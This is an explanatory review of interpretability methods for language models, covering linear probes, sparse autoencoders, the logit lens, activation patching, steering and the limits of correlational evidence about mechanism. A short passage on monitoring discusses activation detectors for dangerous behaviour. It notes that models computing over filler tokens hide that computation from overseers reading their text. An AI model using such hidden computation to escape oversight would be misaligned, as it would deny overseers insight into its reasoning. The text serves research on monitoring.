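# Locating task-relevant information in language model activations, and what correlations can show about mechanism

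## Activations, token positions and the questions asked of them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues. It computes the prediction entirely through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which anyone who has the model's files can record. Much of the research in interpretability, the study of the insides of such networks, tries to find where in these numbers a model holds a given piece of information, such as a fact it has retrieved, an intermediate result, or the answer it is about to give. Most of the methods look for correlations between the numbers and the information. Researchers disagree about whether such correlations reveal how the model arrives at its output.

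### From a prompt to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens. A token may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. Each token has a token position, its place in the sequence counted from left to right. An embedding table then turns each token number into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers.

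That vector passes up through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector rather than overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and lets any layer read what any earlier layer added. Here, an activation means the vector a model computes at one layer for one token position.

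Each layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on every position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write a layer as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.)

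Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another. A layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes three vectors from the activation at every position: a query, a key and a value. At position $t$ the head compares the query there with the keys at $t$ and at all earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mix of the values to the residual stream:

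$$\Delta h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the matrix $W_O$ maps the mixed values back to the size of the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what information it gets from them. Because $s \le t$, no position receives information from a later one.

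After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which gives a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and each token of that reasoning becomes another position with its own activations.

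The keys and values of earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Apart from the visible tokens, this cache contains everything that later positions can take from an earlier one. Attention in each layer uses the activations that enter that layer, so whatever the last layer adds at a position is used only for that position's own prediction.

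### One prompt as a grid

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) lays out the activations of one prompt as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers per cell, so a twenty-token prompt fills 680 cells with about 1.7 million numbers. DeepSeek V3, a much larger open model, has 61 layers and 7,168 numbers per cell, so twenty tokens would produce about 8.7 million. Information in the grid moves only upward, either within a column or into columns to the right.

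A question from *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) illustrates the grid: "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The answer is 74 + 6 = 80. The natural task variables, the quantities needed to solve the task, are 74, 6 and 80.

The architecture rules out some locations for these numbers. No column to the left of "tungsten" can hold the 74 as a fact about this prompt, because nothing there yet distinguishes tungsten from iron. For the same reason, the 80 cannot appear before "carbon". To answer correctly straight away, the model must favour the token "80" in the top cell of the last column, because it predicts the next token from that cell.

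Within those limits, the model could still compute the answer in several ways. The MLPs might retrieve 74 halfway up the tungsten column, and attention might then carry the number to the end of the prompt. Or attention might carry over only the identity of the element, with the lookup happening in the last column. Brauer and colleagues place filler tokens, such as dots or counting numbers, between the question and the word "Answer:". The filler contains no information about chemistry, but it gives the model extra columns to compute in. If the model writes a chain of thought, a column may contain 74 simply because the token there is "74". The model may also never represent one of these quantities as a separate number, since the list of task variables comes from the person who analysed the task.

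### Present, located, used

Someone studying the tungsten question can ask whether the activations contain the 74, which cells contain it, and whether the model uses it there to produce the 80. People often treat these as one question, partly because the word "represents" is used for all three.

It is hard to define when information is present in an activation. The word "tungsten" fixes the atomic number, so a decoder with the periodic table built into it could return 74 from the embedding alone, before the first layer has run. A decoder that could also add would get 80 from any activation that identifies both elements. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property encoded in an activation from one that the decoder computes from it. To address this problem, researchers usually keep the decoder simple, often linear, and speak of decodability, which is how well decoders of a given class can predict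 the task variable from the activation. A claim of presence is then always relative to that class, since a more flexible decoder might find the 74 when a linear one fails.

A correlation between activations and the 74, measured over many prompts with different elements, is direct evidence about whether the number is present. It is also evidence about where the number is, as long as "where" means "where this kind of decoder succeeds". It is not direct evidence about whether the model uses the number. For example, the 74 might be decodable in the column of the word "plus" but only be a by-product there, while the attention heads that feed the answer take their values from the tungsten column and give "plus" no weight. Zahedi and colleagues also warn of the opposite case, in which information that matters to the output can't be read with the tool at hand. How much a correlation can contribute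 to a causal conclusion depends on how the data were produced and which rival explanations they exclude.

The distinction between information that can be decoded and information the model uses matters more for some purposes than for others. Explaining the mechanism, the steps by which the model gets from the prompt to 80, requires knowing which information it uses, and many of the cells from which 74 can be decoded may play no part in those steps. Editing also requires knowing this. Barez and colleagues describe methods for correcting a model's facts that first search for the MLP layers with a causal effect on the recall of a fact and then rewrite the weights there. A layer from which the fact can merely be decoded could be the wrong one to rewrite.

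Monitoring is less demanding, because a classifier that flags dangerous activations can be worth running even if the model doesn't use the pattern it detects. Barez and colleagues defend simple detectors for this reason. But the pattern must continue to accompany the danger in conditions the developers did not test, which is harder to count on when nobody knows why the two occurred together. Such detectors are still desirable because, as Brauer and colleagues point out, when a model computes over rows of dots, an overseer can learn nothing about the computation from the model's visible text.

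### Reading an activation

A **linear probe** is a small classifier or regressor that predicts a task variable from an activation. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$ so as to minimise the error on labelled examples, and $g$ is a softmax for classification or does nothing for regression. For the tungsten question, a researcher would run the model on many pairs of elements, save the activation from one chosen cell each time, label it with the first element's atomic number, and fit the probe. Accuracy on pairs left out of the fitting measures decodability in that cell. Repeating the procedure for every layer and position produces a map of the grid. The language model itself stays untouched throughout, and the probe finds only the variable that the researcher thought to label.

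A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using few of them at a time. An encoder turns the activation $h$ into a code $z$, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

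The function $\sigma$ typically sets negative entries to zero. The code is longer than the activation, commonly four to eight times as long in the middle layers, so an SAE for Gemma's 2,560 numbers might have a code with 20,480 entries. Each entry, together with its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is an SAE feature, and the entry's value in $z$ is how strongly the feature fires at that token position.

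The first term of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the sum of the absolute values in the code, pushes most entries to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The loss uses this sum instead of a count of nonzero entries because the count has no useful gradient for training. Designers usually also fix the length of each decoder column. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the columns to match, without making the code any sparser. Some newer variants drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

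This training produces features without labels. A person or another language model then looks at the passages where a feature fires most strongly and writes a label, such as "chemical elements". The label therefore summarises a correlation between the feature's activity and the content of the text.

The **logit lens**, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, requires no training. It takes an activation from partway up the grid and sends it straight through the model's own output step:

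$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its unembedding. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction at that layer on the assumption that later layers add nothing more. If "80" ranks first in the last column ten layers below the top, the activation already points towards the answer in the terms the output step works in. The method can show only what the vocabulary has tokens for. It also assumes that the middle layers lay out information in the same format as the last one, which they may not.

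### Changing an activation

An intervention replaces an activation $h$ with some other vector $h'$ during a run and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Only cells above the edit, in the same column or further right, can change as a result. Barez and colleagues define the effect on a prompt $x$ as

$$s(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[h \leftarrow h']})),$$

where $f$ is the model and $M$ is a score computed from its output, for instance the logit of "80" minus the logit of a rival answer.

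**Ablation** removes something. The bluntest versions set the output of a whole component to zero or to its average over many prompts. A finer version deletes a single direction $w$, such as the one a probe has learned, and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w .$$

If removing the direction that encodes the first number stops the model from adding correctly, the model probably used that direction. If it still adds as well as before, it may be using a second copy of the number elsewhere in the activations.

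**Activation patching** replaces an activation with one from another run, $h' = h_{\text{other}}$, taken from the same layer and position. A researcher might run the model on "iron plus carbon", whose answer is 26 + 6 = 32, and copy the activation for "iron" into the tungsten run. The two prompts have to line up token by token, so the replacement element's name must have as many tokens as "tungsten". An answer of 32 would show causal use in the sense needed here, because the behaviour changes in the way the new information predicts, whereas an answer of 57 would show only that the edit disturbed something. A related technique replaces key-value cache entries at chosen positions with those from another run, which changes what later positions can draw from them.

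**Steering** adds a direction instead of replacing the whole vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v .$$

A common choice for $v$ is the average activation over prompts of one kind minus the average over prompts of another, such as prompts about iron minus prompts about tungsten. $v$ can also be the weights of a linear probe or a decoder column from an SAE, so steering can test directions that correlational methods have found. The multiplier $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A large enough $\alpha$ can drive the activation outside the range that ordinary text produces, and the model's response may then be weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text.

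## What a statistical association can show in principle

If a probe recovers 74 from the tungsten column, the activations there are statistically associated with atomic number. Mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, can quantify such associations exactly, but it is nearly useless for locating information inside a model because it doesn't account for how hard the information is to extract.

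### Information and ease of extraction

The entropy $H(T)$ of a task variable $T$ is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the activations, in bits. $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation $R$. The difference is the mutual information:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

If $T$ is equally likely to be any of 64 atomic numbers, $H(T)$ is 6 bits, and an activation that determines the number carries all 6. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed that probes should estimate this amount of information. On that view, researchers should always prefer the most accurate probe, however complex, because a better predictor gives a tighter estimate.

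The data-processing inequality is a theorem showing that computation on data cannot add information about anything else. A model computes its activations $R$ from the prompt $X$, so they cannot carry more information about a property $T$ than the prompt does: $I(T;R) \le I(T;X)$. Pimentel and colleagues add that two different sentences will almost never produce the same activations. In principle, one could therefore recover the sentence from its activations, which makes the two quantities equal. Measured by mutual information, BERT, an early transformer from Google, holds exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. An untrained network with random weights would too, provided it gave different sentences different activations.

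Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from BERT's activations and from fastText, a table of word vectors that ignores context. BERT's activations also identify the word, so they must hold at least as much information as the table. Yet the estimates of information were higher for BERT in only five languages and slightly lower in the other six. With limited training data, the probes had failed to extract all the available information. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the field should study how easily information can be extracted, but left it to others to define ease of extraction.

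Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer one. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear ones, and measure how much the best member of that family gains from seeing the activation:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](T)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(T \mid R).$$

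Here $f[R](T)$ is the probability that the predictor $f$ assigns to the true value of $T$, and $\varnothing$ means that $f$ receives no activation as input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this "V-information" equals the mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, V-information equals the variance of $T$ multiplied by $R^2$, the share of variance that a linear regression explains. An ordinary probe score therefore estimates the information that one class of decoder can use.

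Computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its subject before and after decryption, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted version. Similarly, the embedding of "tungsten" in a language model identifies the element, and later layers may rearrange that information so that a simple decoder can find the atomic number.

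Even a linear probe can memorise a separate number for each element straight from the embeddings, because the periodic table has just over a hundred elements and Gemma's activations have 2,560 entries. Such a probe would pass a test on new pairs of elements from its training data but fail on an element missing from that data. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) address this kind of problem by measuring what an activation adds to a baseline such as the input embedding. In two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, they found that the part-of-speech information missing from the input layer stayed accessible much deeper than part-of-speech information as a whole. The overall score had hidden this because it also included information from the embeddings, and that information faded with depth.

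Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, puts the data-processing inequality to practical use. No probe can beat the best possible prediction from the full input, so that prediction is a ceiling. The best prediction from some simpler part of the input is a floor. Garg reports where a probe's score falls between them:

$$\text{share of the range} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

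Comparing a probe's score with its floor and ceiling can reverse the reading of a result. Garg trained small transformers to combine the findings of several scientific studies, a task that requires inferring how much the true effect varies between studies. On test data where measurement noise mattered more, the $R^2$ of a probe for one key quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data revealed less about the quantity, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe's share of the available range rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower $R^2$ is not evidence that the model's internal estimate got worse.

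### When the probe is right and the model is wrong

Probes sometimes recover the correct answer on questions that the model gets wrong. It is tempting to conclude that the model had the answer and lost it in the last step. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why this doesn't follow. Their prompts list several entities, each with a task, then insert distracting text and ask for the task of one entity. Let $Z$ be the correct task, $R$ the final activation just before the output step, $S$ the logits of the candidate tasks, and $\hat Z$ the candidate with the highest logit. The model computes $S$ from $R$, and $\hat Z$ from $S$, so uncertainty about $Z$ can only stay the same or grow along the way:

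$$H(Z \mid R) \le H(Z \mid S) \quad\text{and}\quad H(Z \mid S) \le H(Z \mid \hat Z).$$

Any gap in the first inequality is information that the output step discards. A gap in the second arises only from keeping the top-scoring answer and discarding the other scores. Comparing a probe on $R$ with the model's answer measures both gaps at once.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two options. Let $Z$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $R = Z$, and let the two logits be $S = (0, Z-2)$. The logits are then $(0,-2)$ or $(0,-1)$, so the model always picks option 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on $R$ is right on every one of those errors, but the second logit also reveals $Z$. The entropy of $Z$ is 0 bits given $R$, 0 bits given $S$ and 1 bit given the model's choice, so the output step from $R$ to $S$ discards no information about $Z$.

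A fairer test compares a decoder of the final activation with a decoder of the logits. Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model with public snapshots from throughout its training. On 193 errors of the last snapshot, the activation decoder identified the correct task 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%. The difference in their prediction loss was close to zero, with an interval extending well above and below zero. These results give no sign that information is lost at the output step, but with 20 training examples per class, the decoders could easily have missed a modest loss of information.

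### Three networks small enough to check by hand

Suppose one unit in a network holds a signal mixed with noise, $x_1 = s + n$, and another holds only the noise, $x_2 = n$, where $s$ and $n$ are independent. The decoder $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $s$ perfectly and gives both units weights of the same size, even though $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $s$. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example, with a heartbeat as the noise, to warn against using decoder weights to locate a signal. In another of their examples, the best classifier puts twice as much weight on the uninformative channel as on the informative one.

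Haufe and colleagues also prove a formula that converts the decoder's weights $w$ into a pattern $a$, which gives the strength of the signal in each unit. With $\Sigma_x$ for the covariance matrix of the units, and $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_n^2$ for the variances of signal and noise, the example works out as

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)} = \frac{1}{\sigma_s^2}\begin{pmatrix}\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2\\ \sigma_n^2 & \sigma_n^2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

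The pattern $a$ correctly places the signal in $x_1$ alone. Its difference from the weights $w$ matters when steering a model with a probe's weights. Adding $a$ to the units raises the signal by one and leaves the noise unchanged, whereas adding $w$ raises the signal by two and also shifts the noise. Removing $x_2$ will still harm the network's output if the network itself computes $x_1 - x_2$, even though $x_2$ holds no information about $s$.

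Now add a third unit, $x_3 = s$, which no later layer reads. A probe on $x_3$ scores 100%, and setting $x_3$ to zero changes nothing in the output. Training the probe on all three units doesn't show which ones the network uses. Every decoder of the form $\alpha(x_1 - x_2) + (1-\alpha)x_3$ is perfect, and the usual slight penalty on large weights favours $\alpha = 1/3$. The weights are then $1/3$, $-1/3$ and $2/3$, so the unit that the network doesn't use gets the largest weight.

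The opposite failure occurs in a network whose output is $y = a \text{ XOR } b$, which is 1 when exactly one of the units $a$ and $b$ is 1. Flipping either unit always flips the output. But if the units behave like independent fair coins, neither correlates with the output, because $y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the value of either unit alone. A linear classifier on both units can get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, does no better than chance because its best fit ignores both units and always predicts 50%. The linearly usable information is therefore zero, although the mutual information between the pair and the output is one bit.

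A small nonlinear probe on both units would predict the output, but no probe on one unit alone would. The exact cancellation depends on the data being balanced. If $b$ is 1 in 90% of the examples, a probe on $a$ alone predicts the output with 90% accuracy. But careful experimenters deliberately balance their data, which removes this kind of clue.

### Causal structures behind one correlation

When a probe finds that an activation predicts a task variable or the model's answer, at least four structures could be responsible:

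- The model uses the information. Later layers take the 74 from the tungsten column and add 6 to it.
- The information is an unread by-product, like $x_3$.
- A shared cause drives both. Certain words in a prompt might change the activations at one layer and, by a separate route, make a chat model refuse to answer.
- The dataset creates the link. If every question adds carbon, the answer is always the first number plus 6, and a probe for the answer can succeed in the tungsten column before the model has read the word "carbon".

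Garg found links of the last kind in published work by trying to predict the labels used for several well-known probes from the text alone, using counts of short strings of characters or words. On statements comparing the size of two numbers, this method predicted whether the statement was true with 97–99% accuracy, so a probe's success there means little. It also predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 92–98% accuracy, against 94–98% for probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The role-played conversations in that dataset were designed to reveal these attributes, so the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them. When the test moved from number comparisons to Spanish–English translations, the text baseline dropped to 49%, while truth probes still reached 97%.

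Researchers can rule out some of these structures without intervening on the activations. In *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015) distinguish experiments that study brain activity after a stimulus from those that study brain activity before a response. If the experimenter assigns stimuli at random, no other factor can influence both the stimulus and later brain activity, so a correlation between them must come from the stimulus. The same reasoning applies to prompts. If researchers choose both elements at random and keep the rest of the wording fixed, differences in the tungsten column that correlate with the first element are effects of that element. Correlations between activations and the model's answer remain ambiguous, because something earlier in the computation may cause both.

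Weichwald and colleagues also derive rules for excluding causes. An activation that is independent of the response cannot cause it. An activation that predicts the response, but adds nothing to the prediction once all the other activations are known, cannot be a direct cause. Both rules assume "faithfulness", meaning that no independence in the data arises by coincidence. The first rule fails in the XOR network, where $a$ is independent of an output that it helps to determine. The second fails in the network with the unread copy, where $x_1$ adds nothing once $x_2$ and $x_3$ are known, although the network uses $x_1$ and not $x_3$. Faithfulness is a riskier assumption for language models than for noisy brain recordings, because a model's activations are exact functions of one another and may contain many copies of the same information.

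### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not by itself answer questions at a higher one. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to research on language models. Its main example is a chat model's refusal of harmful requests, which users try to get around with prompts known as jailbreaks.

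| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | Whether this layer computes refusal, or the model uses what is there |
| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The edit changes refusal under the conditions tested. | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
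| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, which the model answered, would a different activation have produced a refusal? | The edit would have caused a refusal in this run. | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

An association between an activation $h$ and an output $y$ means that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. A claim about an intervention concerns $p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(h := \tilde h))$, where "do" means that the researcher sets $h$ to the value $\tilde h$, overriding whatever normally determines it.

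No amount of statistical association can replace intervention. A second network could have the same three units as the network with the unread copy, but compute its output from $x_3$ and ignore the other two. The two networks would have identical activations and outputs on every input, so a probe could not tell them apart even with unlimited data. Setting $x_3$ to zero would distinguish them in a single run.

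To illustrate counterfactuals, Joshi and colleagues take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have written if layer 5 had held the activation from "The Colosseum is in". Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions of the original run, change the activation, and compute the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary activation patching does only the second step.

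That objection seems too strict for claims about the activations themselves, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt through the same weights with one vector changed, without having to infer any unknown conditions. It is stronger when the claim is about a concept such as location. The two landmarks differ in more than their city, and copying the whole activation carries over all of those differences. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question when patching gives the same answer as a true counterfactual.

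Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of how researchers word their results. Language models, under human oversight, graded 186 claims from 50 papers, and 185 of the grades were usable. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supports. In 12.4% it was two levels higher, typically where researchers used a probe and then wrote that the model "encodes" something. The 53.5% figure drops to 47% if phrases like "the circuit" count as convention, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings. Their scheme places "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but no method in the sample went beyond the intervention level, so a reader who sees the word in an abstract has to check the methods section to learn what it means.

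### What makes a state a representation

The word "represents" causes the same trouble, and philosophers have tried to define it. Jacqueline Harding proposes that a language model's state represents a property only if the state carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) similarly say that neural activity represents something if its function is to pass information about that thing to other brain regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour.

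The unread unit $x_3$ meets the criterion of information but not that of use. The criterion of misrepresentation separates representations from mere traces. Smoke is a sign of fire, but smoke without a fire is not an error, because smoke has no function. If the state that normally goes with 74 appears while a model is reading a question about iron, and the model answers as if the element were tungsten, it makes sense to call the state wrong. To establish this, a researcher needs to know what the rest of the model does with the state, which a probe score cannot show.

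Neuroscientists had this argument earlier about brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) examine the "decoder's dictum", the idea that if information can be decoded from neural activity, this is strong evidence about what the activity represents. They argue that the dictum is false and that decodability is a poor guide to content, though they also suggest how to improve on decodability as a guide. *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations* raises four conceptual challenges to the same inference. Researchers who scan human brains often have to rely on decoding because they can rarely set the activity of chosen cells. People who study language models can edit any activation, so they have less excuse for stopping at a correlation.

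It is still reasonable to treat decodability as some evidence of use. Attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so if a linear probe can find a variable, the next layer could pick it up in one step. Pimentel and colleagues have doubts about simple probes, but grant that such probes may reveal whether information is arranged so that later parts of a network can easily use it. Making a variable easier to decode also takes computation, and training puts little pressure on a model to preserve a computation that never affects a prediction.

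But information can also become decodable incidentally. A layer that mixes its inputs for one purpose makes other combinations easier to decode too, and probes can be accurate even on untrained networks with random weights. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments on BERT in which a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much that property mattered to the model's own task.

How much a successful probe should count depends on how often probes succeed on variables that the model does not use. Writing $D$ for "a probe decodes the variable", Bayes' rule gives

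$$\frac{P(\text{used} \mid D)}{P(\text{unused} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{used})}{P(D \mid \text{unused})} \times \frac{P(\text{used})}{P(\text{unused})}.$$

In a hypothetical case, linear probes succeed on 95% of the variables a model uses and 80% of those it doesn't use. A success then multiplies the odds that the model uses a variable by only about 1.2, while a failure cuts them to a quarter, so a failure is stronger evidence against use than a success is for it. If probes succeeded on just 5% of the unused variables, a success would multiply the odds by 19. Researchers can lower the success rate on unused variables through study design, for instance by testing a probe on elements that never appeared in its training data.

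## Probing across layers and token positions

Most correlational evidence about where language models hold information comes from probes, and small choices in a study's design can change what its results mean. Alain and Bengio proposed the method in 2016 for image classifiers. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer, without changing the network, and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. They described their probes as "thermometers used to measure the temperature simultaneously at many different locations". *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) instead compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own ability as well as on their materials.

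Also in 2019, Hewitt and Manning used probes to look for grammar in BERT. Their "structural probe" learns a matrix $B$ for which the distance

$$d(i,j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert_2^2$$

between the activations of two words matches the number of steps between those words in the sentence's syntax tree. The two turned out to be highly correlated. As Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Decodability*, later experiments with specially built sentences found it difficult to separate syntax from meaning, or from how close together the words stand.

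### A probing study from start to finish

The researcher first chooses a task variable, such as the first element's atomic number in the tungsten question. If the variable is whether the model's answer is correct, the researcher has to collect the model's answers and compare each one with a reference answer.

The model then processes every prompt once while software saves the activations. Ten thousand twenty-token prompts in Gemma-3-4B-it fill about 35 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so many studies save only a few positions. Positions must also be comparable between prompts. Element names split into different numbers of tokens, so the eighth token may be part of the name in one prompt and the word "plus" in another. The usual solution is to align prompts by role, for example by taking the last token of the first element's name.

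Next, the researcher splits the data into training, validation and test sets. Some elements must be left out of training entirely so that the probe can't succeed by memorising a number for each element. *What do your logits know?* similarly puts all questions about an image, including its blurred and noisy versions, in the same set.

The researcher then trains one probe per cell of the grid, or 680 for the twenty-token prompt. They use the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights and, if the study reports a best cell, to pick that cell. Picking the best of 680 cells on the test set would overstate that cell's accuracy. Even if no cell held the variable, about 34 of the 680 would pass a significance test at the 5% level. One remedy is to shuffle the labels many times, rebuild the whole map after each shuffle, and compare the real map's best score with the best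 score from each shuffled map.

Because attention is causal, no position before "tungsten" can encode the 74, so a probe that beats chance there indicates a flaw in the data, such as a difference in wording that goes with the element. At later positions, a sudden rise in accuracy marks the layer at which the number becomes easy to decode. The model may have computed the number there, or attention may have copied it from another position. High accuracy in the layers above may only mean that the number has remained in the residual stream.

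Probes can also decode information that has nothing to do with the task. *What do your logits know?* describes probes on three vision-language models that answered yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in an image. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly everything about the scene with near-perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of background objects that no question had mentioned.

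### Logistic, difference-of-means and attention-pooled probes

A logistic probe for a two-way label $y_i = \pm 1$ chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2 .$$

A difference-of-means probe needs no such fitting. It takes the average activation for each label, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and sets

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_- ,$$

with the threshold halfway between the averages. If both classes scatter around their averages in the same bell-shaped way, with covariance $\Sigma$, the most accurate linear direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. Logistic regression approaches this direction as the data grow. The difference of means ignores $\Sigma$, so it cannot cancel noise that several units share.

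In the earlier example of two units, $x_1 = s + n$ and $x_2 = n$, the difference of means puts all its weight on $x_1$. It is therefore less accurate than a logistic probe, but it recovers the signal pattern rather than the decoder weights. It is also less prone to overfitting, which matters when a study has a few hundred examples to fit 2,560 weights.

Both kinds of probe require the researcher to choose a position. An attention-pooled probe learns one. It gives every position a score, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and classifies the weighted average:

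$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}_t(q \cdot h_t), \qquad \hat{y} = g\Big(w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t + b\Big).$$

The parameters $q$, $w$ and $b$ are trained together. This suits long texts in which the relevant token could be anywhere. But the weights $\alpha_t$ are an unreliable guide to where the information is. If two positions hold the same information, the probe can do equally well by putting all its weight on either one. The extra parameters also make it easier for the probe to overfit the training data.

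### Truthfulness by token position

Token position matters a great deal in one of the most common uses of probes, predicting whether a model's answer is true. Earlier studies usually took the activation at the last token of the answer or question. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models from the Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B families write free-form answers of any length to questions from ten datasets. They marked each answer as correct or wrong and trained linear probes across layers and tokens.

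They also used a language model to locate the "exact answer tokens", defined as those that would change the answer's correctness if altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

The measure is the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the answer went on, peaked at the exact answer tokens, and rose again towards the end, though not as high. Middle and later layers often gave the best results. The pattern recurred in nearly all the datasets and models.

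| AUC for detecting wrong answers | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Math | Llama 3, TriviaQA | Llama 3, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at last generated token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in exact answer, no probe | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

The benefit varies. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer added 0.14 for Mistral but only 0.02 for Llama 3. The method in the last row uses only the model's confidence in the answer tokens, not its internal activations, and for Llama 3 it scores nearly as well as the probe.

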